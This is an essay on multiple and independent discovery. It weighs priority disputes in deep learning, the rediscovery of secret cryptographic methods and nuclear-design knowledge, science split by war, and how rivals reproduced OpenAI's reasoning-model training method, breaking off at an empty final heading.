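Very deep networks used to be almost impossible to train, because the gradient shrinks as it passes backwards through the layers. If each of 50 layers halves it, only about one part in 10¹⁵ reaches the first layer. A remedy is to let each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

y = F(x) + x

Since each layer adds its input x to F(x), the layer's slope is 1 plus the slope of F. If the slope of F is 0.01 at every layer, the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.6 over 50 layers instead of vanishing.

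Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published this design, the residual network, in December 2015, and won that year's main image-recognition contest with a network of 152 layers. Seven months earlier, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published highway networks, which mix a layer's output H(x) with its input:

y = T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x

The gate T(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set.

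Schmidhuber argues that a residual network is a highway network whose gates are always open. Kaiming He and his colleagues described highway networks as concurrent work and stressed that their own shortcuts had no gates to learn and never closed. They also pointed out that highway networks had not yet gained accuracy beyond 100 layers.

The formulas support something in between. If T is ½, the highway layer gives half of H(x) + x, which is a residual layer at half size. But the published highway layer cannot pass both H(x) and x at full strength, because its two weights must add up to 1. Schmidhuber's claim is exactly true only for a more general version with separate gates. Anyone who wanted to train a 100-layer network could have used either design, so by the functional standard they are one idea. It is doubtful that the two designs were independent, though, since He's team had seven months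 to read about highway networks and had done so by the time they published.

### Associative memory and the Nobel Prize

An associative memory recovers a complete pattern from a damaged one. Suppose a network of three units, each holding +1 or −1, stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1). It gives each pair of units a weight equal to the product of their values in the pattern, so the weight is 1 between the first two units and −1 between the third and each of the others. If the third unit flips to +1 by mistake, its weighted input from the other two is −1 − 1 = −2. The sum is negative, so the unit switches back to −1.

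The Hopfield network is named after John Hopfield, who published it in 1982. Shun'ichi Amari, who had tried to train layered networks in the 1960s, had already published a learning network of this kind in 1972. The physicist William Little described a closely related one in 1974, with units that changed at random.

Hopfield's main addition was an energy, a number computed from the state of the whole network:

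E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here sᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum counts each pair twice. In the example, the damaged pattern has energy 1 and the stored one has energy −3. If the weights are the same in both directions and the units update one at a time, the energy never rises, so the network must settle. Physicists already used the same mathematics for magnets, which led many of them to take up neural networks.

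Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. Schmidhuber objected that Amari had published the network ten years before Hopfield. He has a good case on priority, since Amari had the units, the learning rule and the recall of stored patterns. Hopfield's defenders can reply that the energy function was new to these networks and useful, and that Hinton's Boltzmann machine builds on it. A prize for influence could reasonably go to someone other than the first person to publish.

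It is less clear whether Hopfield found the network independently. Amari and Little had both published in English, in journals that an American physicist could easily have read. Hopfield started from the physics of magnets, which suggests that he did much of the work himself, but Little had used a similar approach, and ten years is long enough for an idea to spread by word of mouth.

### Fast weights and linear attention

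In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed a memory in which one network learns to change the weights of a second, running network. The memory stores a value under a label, called a key, by adding the product of the two to the weights. It looks up a value by multiplying the weights by a query. If the weights start at zero, storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1) makes them (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) then returns 5.

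Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for translation in September 2014, looks quite different. It keeps every word of the sentence, scores how relevant each one is to the word being written, and takes a weighted average. This becomes expensive for long texts, because the work grows with the square of the length. In 2020, Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues made a cheaper version, linear attention, in which the score is a plain product of key and query. The order of the multiplications then no longer matters:

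Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The left side compares the query q with every stored key. The right side adds everything up in advance and multiplies once by the query, just as the memory in the example does. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that linear attention is equivalent to the fast weights of the early 1990s, apart from details such as the scaling of the result.

Schmidhuber was already drawing attention to his old work two years before the transformer appeared. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber (2015) complained that a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton presented new memory networks while ignoring "very similar proposals of the early 1990s", including fast weights.

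But the equivalence covers only linear attention, and most chatbots use attention that is not linear. It applies an exponential to each score, so the contributions of earlier tokens can't be summed in advance. The 1991 report therefore anticipated linear transformers much better than it did the original transformer. Katharopoulos and colleagues developed linear transformers while trying to reduce the computation transformers need, so they probably found the idea independently. They could have had a hint from a 2016 paper in which Hinton and others connected fast weights with attention.

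### Training networks against each other

In a generative adversarial network, one network generates images and a second classifies images as real or generated. The generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies as real, so both improve together. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the method in June 2014. Goodfellow has recalled that he had the idea during an argument in a Montreal bar and got it working the same night.

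Schmidhuber argues that generative adversarial networks are a special case of the artificial curiosity he proposed in 1990. In that scheme, one network chooses actions and another predicts their results. The first is rewarded when the second is wrong, so it learns to increase the error that the second learns to reduce. If the action is to produce an image and the result is whether the image is real, the two methods are largely the same. He also points to his 1991 work on predictability minimisation, in which each unit of a code is trained to be hard to predict from the other units.

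Goodfellow and colleagues discussed predictability minimisation in their published paper. They argued that it used the contest between networks only to encourage the units of a code to be independent of each other, while their own method trained the networks through the contest alone.

Schmidhuber is right that he had the contest between two networks well before generative adversarial networks appeared in 2014, but nobody had used it to generate realistic images, and recognizing that it could do so was a large part of the discovery. The closest match may be a 2010 blog post in which Olli Niemitalo described training a network to fill in missing parts of an image well enough to fool a second network. He never built it, and his version would have produced only one output for each input. Few researchers saw the post, so it is reasonable evidence that more than one person could have thought of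 the method.

### Was the transformer a singleton?

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer in June 2017. It processes all the words of a text at once, without a recurrent network. Each of its many layers uses attention to set how much each word draws on the others. No other team is known to have published the same design independently, so it may have been invented only once.

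Nearly all of the transformer's parts already existed. Bahdanau's team had used attention, and others had applied it within a single sentence in 2016. Kaiming He's team had used the shortcut around each layer. Jimmy Ba and colleagues had introduced layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer to a steady scale, in 2016. In 2015 Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had stacked several rounds of attention and marked the order of the items to answer questions about short stories. The transformer's main new part was multi-head attention, which runs several small attention calculations side by side so that each can detect something different.

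Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook came close to the full transformer design in May 2017, a month before the transformer was published. Their translation system also dropped recurrent networks, marked word positions and used attention in every layer of the decoder. Within each sentence, however, it still used convolutions, which combine only neighbouring words. It scored about 25 points on a standard English-to-German test, against 28 for the largest transformer. In 2016, a team at Google had compared pairs of sentences using attention and no recurrent network. That work was closer in spirit to the transformer, but one of the team, Jakob Uszkoreit, later helped invent the transformer, so it was an earlier step by partly the same people.

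If Google had kept the transformer to itself, someone at Facebook or elsewhere might well have replaced the convolutions with attention within a year or two. This is only a guess, since researchers in the 1960s had the main ingredients of backpropagation and did not combine them, although there were far more researchers in 2017 and they could test a new combination in days.

### Spiro's catalogue

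In April 2026, Spiro, an independent researcher, tried to count such cases in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*. The paper compares AI architectures with living species, which often evolve the same feature separately, as happened with eyes. It lists 14 architectural traits that different groups invented between three and five times. Attention, normalisation, gates, position markers and a way of learning by comparing examples are each listed as invented five times.

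Spiro then applied a stricter rule, counting two inventions as separate only if they had no authors in common and served different kinds of task. This reduced the number of origins for attention from five to four, in language, images, video and systems that combine several kinds of data. The counts for normalisation and gates also fell to four.

Four origins is still a lot, but the rule does not test whether the later researchers had read the earlier work. In late 2017, for example, Xiaolong Wang and colleagues published an attention-like network for video. It would count as a separate origin because it served a different task from the transformer and none of its authors had worked on the transformer. Yet Wang's team cited the transformer and presented their network as a generalisation of its attention. Spiro acknowledges that research groups, unlike species, read each other's papers, and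 treats the counts as upper bounds.

The catalogue also includes only traits with at least three inventions, so, like Ogburn and Thomas's list, it can't give a rate. Spiro calculates that AI architectures converge about 50,000 times more intensely than living things, but the calculation divides the AI count by about 20 research groups and the biological count by millions of species. Twenty groups seems too low for the whole field, and a higher number would shrink the result in proportion. The catalogue is useful as a list of cases, which need checking because it is the work of one author. Huang's count suggested the opposite, that multiples in AI are rare, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two.

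### How independent were they?

The table grades the independence of each case. Independence is strong if the later discoverers had too little time to copy the earlier work, fair if they could have seen it but seem to have reached the idea in their own way, and weak if they discussed it in their own paper and there is little evidence that they started separately.

| Idea | Claimants | Time gap | How close the results are | Independence |
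|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Kingma and Welling; Rezende and colleagues | Under a month | Very close | Strong |
| Flow matching | Liu and Gong; Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden; Lipman and colleagues | About a month | Equivalent in the usual case | Strong |
| SiLU or Swish | Hendrycks and Gimpel; Elfwing and colleagues; Ramachandran and colleagues | 8 months, then 8 more | Identical when β = 1 | Fair |
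| Encoder-decoder translation | Kalchbrenner and Blunsom; Cho and colleagues; Sutskever and colleagues | 11 months in all | Partial | Weak |
| Highway and residual networks | Srivastava and colleagues; He and colleagues | 7 months | Close | Weak |
| Associative memory | Amari; Little; Hopfield | 10 years | Close, but Hopfield added the energy | Unclear |
| Fast weights and linear attention | Schmidhuber; Katharopoulos and colleagues | 29 years | Nearly equivalent | Fair |
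| Adversarial training | Schmidhuber; Niemitalo; Goodfellow and colleagues | 24 years | Partial and disputed | Fair |
| Transformer | The Google team | None | Others had most of the parts | No second discoverer |

The two strong cases also have the shortest gaps between discoveries, partly because of how independence is judged. In an open field where researchers read each other's work, the best evidence that a team did not copy is that it had no time to. For the same reason, later rediscoveries are recorded mainly when the first version was obscure, such as a technical report from 1991 or a blog post.

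Even the obscure cases are known only because somebody found them. Schmidhuber is a claimant or critic in four of the eight multiples, and other forgotten ideas may have had no such advocate.

The table cannot show how easily someone else would have found an idea that has only one known discoverer. Rivals may have been a few weeks behind, as with flow matching, or nobody may have been close for decades, as with Mendel's laws, and the two cases look the same once the first paper is out.

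## How long did secret or blocked knowledge take to be found again?

Secrecy, war and politics have occasionally kept a discovery from people who would otherwise have read about it and could have made it themselves. These cases are the best evidence of how long rediscovery takes.

### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a key, a secret setting that scrambles and unscrambles the text. A network of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 keys for every pair to be able to talk privately, which is 4,950 for a hundred people and 499,500 for a thousand. By the 1960s, the British armed forces were having trouble managing all these keys.

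James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that it seemed obvious to everyone, including him, that secure communication needed a secret key, so nobody had a reason to look for a way around it. He changed his mind when he found a 1944 Bell Telephone report. Its unknown author suggested that the recipient of a call could add noise to the line and subtract it at their end, while an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it worked without a key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

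One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary coded messages could work the same way, and he proved within minutes that they could. He imagined three look-up tables that anyone may own. The recipient chooses a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender, who uses it with the second table to scramble the message. The recipient then unscrambles the message with the third table and the secret number. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody else can work backwards to the secret number.

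Ellis wrote this up in January 1970, but nobody could have built the tables, and his colleagues searched for a practical substitute for almost four years without success. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, his mentor described the problem to him in mathematical terms one afternoon, and he worked out the basis of a solution at home that evening. Cocks had been studying number theory, so he thought of factorising. He said it helped that he did not realise how many people had already tried, some of whom had thought the whole idea crazy.

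Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives a small example of the version in general use. The recipient chooses the primes 17 and 31, then publishes their product, 527, and a second number, 7. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the 7th power, divides by 527 and sends the remainder, 128. The recipient raises 128 to the power 343, divides by 527 and gets a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper would have to factorise 527 to work out the 343. That is easy for 527, but nobody knows how to quickly factorise a product several hundred digits long. Cocks always used the product itself as the second number, a difference that Ellis calls superficial.

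Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, found a way for two people to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 3 and 17, and then one secretly picks 6 and the other 7. The first raises 3 to the 6th power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The second does the same with the 7th power and sends 11. The first then raises 11 to the 6th power and the second raises 15 to the 7th. Both results leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 17, and 8 becomes their key.

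### The same ideas in the open

Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a public-key method for a course project in the autumn of 1974. One person sends the other a million puzzles, each hiding a different key. The other solves one at random and uses its key to send back a test message, so the first can tell which key it was. An eavesdropper would have to solve half a million puzzles on average. Diffie estimated that this would take about a year, whereas the correspondents would need a few minutes.

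Merkle dropped the course after his lecturer rejected the proposal. In August 1975 he sent a paper to a journal, where a referee objected that it was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". In *Public-Key Cryptography*, Merkle writes that the editor was also bothered that the paper cited no earlier work, although none was publicly available. The journal published the paper almost three years after he submitted it.

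Whitfield Diffie thought of public-key cryptography at Stanford in May 1975. He had been working on how to share keys and how to sign a digital message, and he realised that one kind of function could solve both problems. His colleague Martin Hellman found the key exchange in May 1976. That autumn their paper reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman set out to build a complete system. Rivest proposed schemes and Adleman attacked them for several months, and in the spring of 1977 the three rediscovered Cocks's method.

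Merkle's proposal came a little under five years after Ellis's report, and Diffie's idea came a little over five years after it. The MIT team was about three and a half years behind Cocks.

Williamson's lead is less certain. His report on the key exchange is dated 10 August 1976, three months after Hellman discovered it and two months after Diffie and Hellman were due to present it at a conference. Hellman was therefore first on the dated documents alone, but Ellis says that Williamson thought of the key exchange long before he wrote it up. If Williamson had the idea soon after his first report, in January 1974, he was about two years ahead.

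These gaps are short considering how few people were looking. In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), Hellman recalled that most of his colleagues thought he was crazy to work on cryptography. They doubted he could find anything new because the US National Security Agency (NSA) had spent decades and a great deal of money on it, and they expected the agency to classify anything good.

The American discoveries look independent of GCHQ's. GCHQ had shared Cocks's method with allied intelligence agencies, so a leak was possible, but there is no sign that one reached Stanford or MIT. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile, states that Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention.

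Diffie had some contact with secret work, but it probably helped him little with the method. The timeline in Furger's *Interview with Whitfield Diffie on the Development of Public Key Cryptography* records that in 1965 he heard a rumour that the NSA planned to encrypt its telephone calls. In 1974 he visited Alan Konheim, who ran IBM's mathematics group. Diffie told *Communications of the ACM* that Konheim could say very little because of a secrecy order, but suggested that he look up Hellman, since two people can work on a problem better than one.

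The MIT team had much more help, because Diffie and Hellman had published a description of what the team needed to build. The team took several months to do what had taken GCHQ almost four years. Ellis's colleagues also had a description, and even a proof that a solution could exist, but they made no progress until someone explained the problem to a number theorist. Having someone with the right training seems to have mattered more than the number of people looking.

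The open researchers also found an idea that, as Ellis acknowledged, nobody at GCHQ had anticipated. Merkle and Hellman published a system based on the knapsack problem, the task of finding which numbers from a list add up to a given total. It was weaker than the ideas GCHQ had found, and Shamir broke the simplest version in 1982. By 1984 Ernie Brickell had broken a far more complicated one.

GCHQ did not use its invention at the time because the computers of the day would have made it slow and expensive. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepts that GCHQ invented the method first but thinks the agency missed its significance. People also had backpropagation before they began using it.

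### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in about 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, using a key of 56 bits (zeros and ones). Each round combines part of the message with bits of the key, then replaces small groups of bits using look-up tables.

Differential cryptanalysis is a method of finding the key by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the difference changes. DES combines message bits with key bits by a rule that gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. For example, the messages 1010 and 0110 differ in the first two places. Combining each with the key 0011 gives 1001 and 0101, which differ in the same two places. The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key.

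The look-up tables turn a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from the first table, in which one input difference leads to the same output difference in 8 of 32 possible pairs, compared with 2 of 32 if all sixteen output differences were equally common. An attacker can gradually work out the key by following the most likely differences through the rounds and checking them against the encrypted messages.

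Coppersmith, who was on the IBM team, says the team knew of this attack by 1974, called it the "T attack", and chose the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to explain its choices, because explaining them would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage over other countries. Many outsiders assumed IBM was hiding a weakness in DES.

The first public signs came in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the MIT system, and Eli Biham began their work the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. In July 1990 Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* described a method that could break eight rounds of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The gap was therefore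 about 14 years to the first partial rediscovery and 16 to the full method.

Differential cryptanalysis took three times as long to rediscover as public-key cryptography, which is odd because many more people were trying to break DES than were trying to do without secret keys. One likely reason is that DES was a poor place to look for this attack. Biham and Shamir's attack on all sixteen rounds needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or about 140 trillion, so someone who had tried the idea on DES in 1980 might well have concluded that it did not work. FEAL, which appeared in 1987, was much weaker, and den Boer broke it within about a year. FEAL also prompted the first version of Biham and Shamir's attack, as they acknowledge in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993).

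The full specification of DES was public, which also gave outsiders a large hint. They worked out several of IBM's unpublished design rules from it. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. An unusually suspicious reader might have concluded that the designers were defending against a particular attack. But knowing that IBM had a secret didn't establish that a powerful attack was feasible, and most of the suspicion was about a trapdoor.

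### Designing a bomb from public sources

After August 1945, it was public knowledge that nuclear weapons worked. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed them, later tested how far outsiders could get toward designing one with this knowledge and a good library. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to get the bomb.

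The laboratory started the project in 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design. A third joined later, and one of the original pair left. Their task was to design a weapon with a militarily useful yield, using only public material. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and experienced designers sent back an estimate of the result.

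The Nth Country Experiment ended in 1967 after about three person-years of work over two and a half calendar years, according to the laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967). The laboratory's experts judged that the bomb design was credible and would probably have worked. Los Alamos had taken a little over two years to produce the first bomb, but with thousands of people.

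This is good evidence that a few capable people can do a great deal once they know that something is possible. It is weaker evidence about how long a lost discovery takes to return, because the physicists worked in a world that already had the bomb. They could read two decades of published nuclear physics, some of which existed only because other people had built weapons and reactors. Their test results also came from experts with real experience, help that a team working alone would not have had. They produced only a paper design, so they did not have to build anything or make the nuclear material, which is one of the hardest parts of any weapons programme.

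In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons if a whole generation stopped designing and testing them. Their argument rests on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as the judgement of when to trust a calculation. Weapons designers told them that newcomers needed years of work beside experienced people to acquire it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that, after such a break, this knowledge would die with its holders, and their successors would have to reinvent much of it even if they had all the documents.

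They supported this with the history of later weapons programmes. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans. Britain did not test one until 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If written knowledge were enough, these programmes should have been much faster than the original. But both countries had to build reactors and produce fissile material, so the dates do not show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

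The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Livermore physicists showed that outsiders could recover a design, while MacKenzie and Spinardi considered everything needed to turn a design into a weapon people could rely on. When the physicists needed that kind of judgement, Livermore's own designers supplied it through the test results.

The more of a lost method someone can write down, the less tacit knowledge should hinder its rediscovery. Cocks's solution and backpropagation each fit into a few lines, and anyone who found either could explain it to a competent programmer in an afternoon. Tacit knowledge would be a more serious obstacle for a method that works only after a long series of small adjustments.

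### Scientists divided by war and politics

The cases so far concern single ideas that people kept secret. War and politics have also separated whole scientific communities, whose members could research anything but had trouble reading the other side's findings.

Clancy describes a 2018 paper by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War. Scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences attended by both sides largely stopped. The share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent.

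Iaria and his colleagues then tested whether the two sides kept working on the same things. They translated paper titles into English, reduced the words to their roots, and used a statistical method to measure how similar their topics were. For each paper, they averaged its similarity to the five closest titles from its own side and to the five closest from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to German and Austrian work as to other American work. During the war, similarity to enemy papers fell further below similarity to papers from the same side each year. The gap stopped widening when the journals began to arrive again, but it did not fully close.

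This is evidence against the idea that any large group of scientists would follow the same path. It is weaker evidence about how long a particular discovery takes to return. Titles show what people were working on, but not whether they reached the same results, and the war lasted only four years. A side that neglected a topic in 1917 might still have taken it up in 1925.

The Cold War lasted much longer. In a 2012 paper that Clancy also reviews, George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied American mathematicians before and after the Soviet Union collapsed. From the 1930s, Andrei Kolmogorov had developed important results in probability and built a school of talented young mathematicians at Moscow State University. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved one of David Hilbert's famous problems and started a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these fields than the size of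 their community would suggest.

Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he could ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers also rose sharply after Soviet mathematicians' isolation ended, which suggests that many of those papers contained something Americans didn't already know.

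The measured rates of simultaneous discovery would predict a large divide in what the two sides knew. If one side made discoveries steadily for 40 years, none leaked, and the other side had a 2.5 per cent chance each year of making any given one itself, about 63 per cent would still be unknown to the other side at the end. For important ideas, Clancy's illustrative rate of 10 per cent gives about 23 per cent. Nobody has done the count needed to test this, but Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the Soviet Union and checking how many had an American counterpart.

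There is some evidence that the most important ideas did better than average. Levin and Cook found roughly the same theorem about hard computing problems on opposite sides of the divide. Borjas and Doran found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics greatly affected American mathematicians' jobs, but had little effect on how many papers the Americans published or how often others cited them. Perhaps the major results had already crossed, since the isolation was never complete, or Americans had found them independently.

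The results that one side never found were not necessarily especially difficult. Mathematicians in Moscow could reach them because Kolmogorov's students were already working on related problems, and America had no such group. If a method and the research around it were both lost, other people might have to rebuild that research before anyone could find the method again.

### The cases side by side

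The numbers of searchers in the table are rough, because nobody kept a list of the people who tried and failed.

| Case | Gap | Known searchers | Did they know it was feasible? | Leaks or hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea | About 5 years | Three: Merkle, Diffie and Hellman | No | A rumour about encrypted telephones |
| Cocks's method | About 3½ years | Three at MIT, perhaps others | No, but they had a published description of the goal | None known from GCHQ |
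| Williamson's key exchange | Perhaps 2 years, but none on dated documents | Mainly Diffie and Hellman | No | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14 to 16 years | Many trying to break DES | No | The published design of DES |
| Nth Country Experiment | 2½ years of work, not a true gap | Three, usually two at a time | Yes | Published physics, and test results from experts |
| First World War science | Topics diverged, no single gap | Two large communities | Varied | Journals that arrived late |
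| Soviet mathematics | 20 years or more in some cases | Varied, sometimes few | Usually not | Some papers and letters |

The two cryptographic secrets suggest that people can rediscover an idea they need within about five years, even if only a handful of them are looking, but that it can take three times as long if the obvious place to look is misleading. The physicists at Livermore are the clearest case of a tiny team succeeding quickly, and they were also the only ones who knew from the start that success was possible.

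### Which secrets become known

These gaps are probably shorter than the typical one. Outsiders can learn of a gap only after someone finds the idea again and the original owner admits to having had it. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only when there is clearly nothing more to gain from keeping them, often because someone else has published the same thing. IBM's team likewise spoke up only after Biham and Shamir had published. As with Cavendish's unpublished findings, secret ideas that nobody has found again are missing from the record.

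This effect could be large. If a secret has a 2.5 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the average wait is 40 years. But someone who looked at the records after 20 years would find only the 40 per cent of secrets that had been rediscovered by then, with an average wait of just under ten years.

Even after others rediscover secret work, its owner may take decades to disclose it. GCHQ was about to announce its work in 1987, when a retired intelligence officer published *Spycatcher*, an embarrassing memoir. Singh writes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that this made the agency so cautious that it waited another ten years. It went public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, partly because Cocks was about to give a talk and expected awkward questions. Recognition took longer for Charles Babbage, who broke the Vigenère cipher in about 1854. Singh suspects that the British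 government kept this secret so that it could read enemy messages during the Crimean War. Friedrich Kasiski published a solution nine years later, and scholars recognised Babbage's priority only in the twentieth century.

The starting dates may also be too late. Diffie mentions a report that the NSA's director claimed his agency had discovered public-key cryptography a decade before the academics did. If that were true, the gap would be about ten years instead of five, but the agency offered no public evidence, so there is little reason to rely on the claim. Coppersmith would not tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known about.

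The stories from Soviet mathematics probably err in the other direction, making rediscovery look slower than it typically was. Diaconis's problem got into a newspaper because it had stumped him for 20 years. A reporter would have been much less interested in a problem that both sides had solved in the same month.

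## How fast have rivals reproduced AI companies' secret methods?

GCHQ could keep public-key cryptography completely secret because the agency was not using it. AI companies sell products built with their secret methods, so rivals soon learn that a new method works and can test how good the results are. The best-documented case is the method behind reasoning models. Two rivals published recipes for it about four months after OpenAI announced its own version. Merkle and Diffie were about five years behind Ellis, but they had far less help than OpenAI's rivals did.

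### The first reasoning models

A reasoning model is a chatbot that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported scores on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, the company's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 9 per cent, o1-preview 45 per cent and the finished o1 74 per cent. OpenAI did not publish how it trained the model. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

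In January 2025 two Chinese companies released reasoning models and described how they trained them. DeepSeek's R1 scored 80 per cent on AIME, slightly more than OpenAI's o1. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 used the same general approach, reinforcement learning, and its paper was subtitled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*.

### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, scoring what it produces without showing it how to produce something better. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek's version, which repeats four steps.

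1. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a programming task.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

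The comparison in step 3 uses this formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If one attempt in four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Aᵢ is then 1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Backpropagation uses these values to calculate how to change the weights.

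Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. The first limits the gain from making an attempt more or less likely in one update. The second penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

If attempts that include checking are right more often, training makes checking more common, so nobody has to teach the model to check its work. But if all four attempts are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so it must already be able to solve some problems by luck. Guo and colleagues write that their starting model could produce plausible solutions because its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

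DeepSeek first applied this training directly to its starting model, without showing it worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the January preprint, explains that the team therefore trained R1 first on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then with reinforcement learning. They then trained it on selected good answers, including some to questions that needed no reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless.

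The method has several workable versions, which should make it easier to find. The usual algorithm for rewarding chatbots, PPO, uses a second large network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. This is difficult when later steps may revise earlier ones. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares whole answers instead and does not need the second network. In a test on mathematics problems, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly as well when they raised it to 1. A rival could have succeeded with either algorithm, but could also have given up on PPO after trying only the usual setting.

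### How independent was R1?

When OpenAI announced o1, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of thought, and that scores kept rising with more training and more thinking time. It also published several example chains. On 4 October 2024, OpenAI posted a talk in which three of its researchers discussed how this training taught o1 to split problems into smaller steps and correct its errors. Rivals therefore knew which kind of training to try, though they still had to choose the problems, the rewards and the algorithm.

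DeepSeek published the GRPO algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it did not get that part of the method from OpenAI's announcement. *Tülu 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, also described rewarding a model for answers that a program could verify, but it came out in November 2024, two months after o1-preview, so it is weaker evidence that others would have found the method without OpenAI.

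DeepSeek may also have learned something from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say they trained the starting model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. But they acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which may have passed on knowledge indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response to peer reviewers' comments, the team clarified what data it had used.

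The OpenAI answers in the starting model's training data probably contained little of o1's own reasoning. DeepSeek released that model in December 2024, three months after o1-preview, so most of the answers probably came from earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought, except for the examples it published. R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy them, because it learned to reason without a stage of training on worked examples. However, its starting model's training data included a lot of other people's reasoning from the web.

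DeepSeek therefore seems to have developed the algorithm largely independently of o1, but o1 probably influenced its decision to use the algorithm on this scale. DeepSeek might have made the same attempt without OpenAI's announcement, but it would have had less reason to spend the money. R1 and Kimi k1.5 are better evidence of independence from each other, since two companies with the same hints reached similar results in the same month.

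### When did the clock start?

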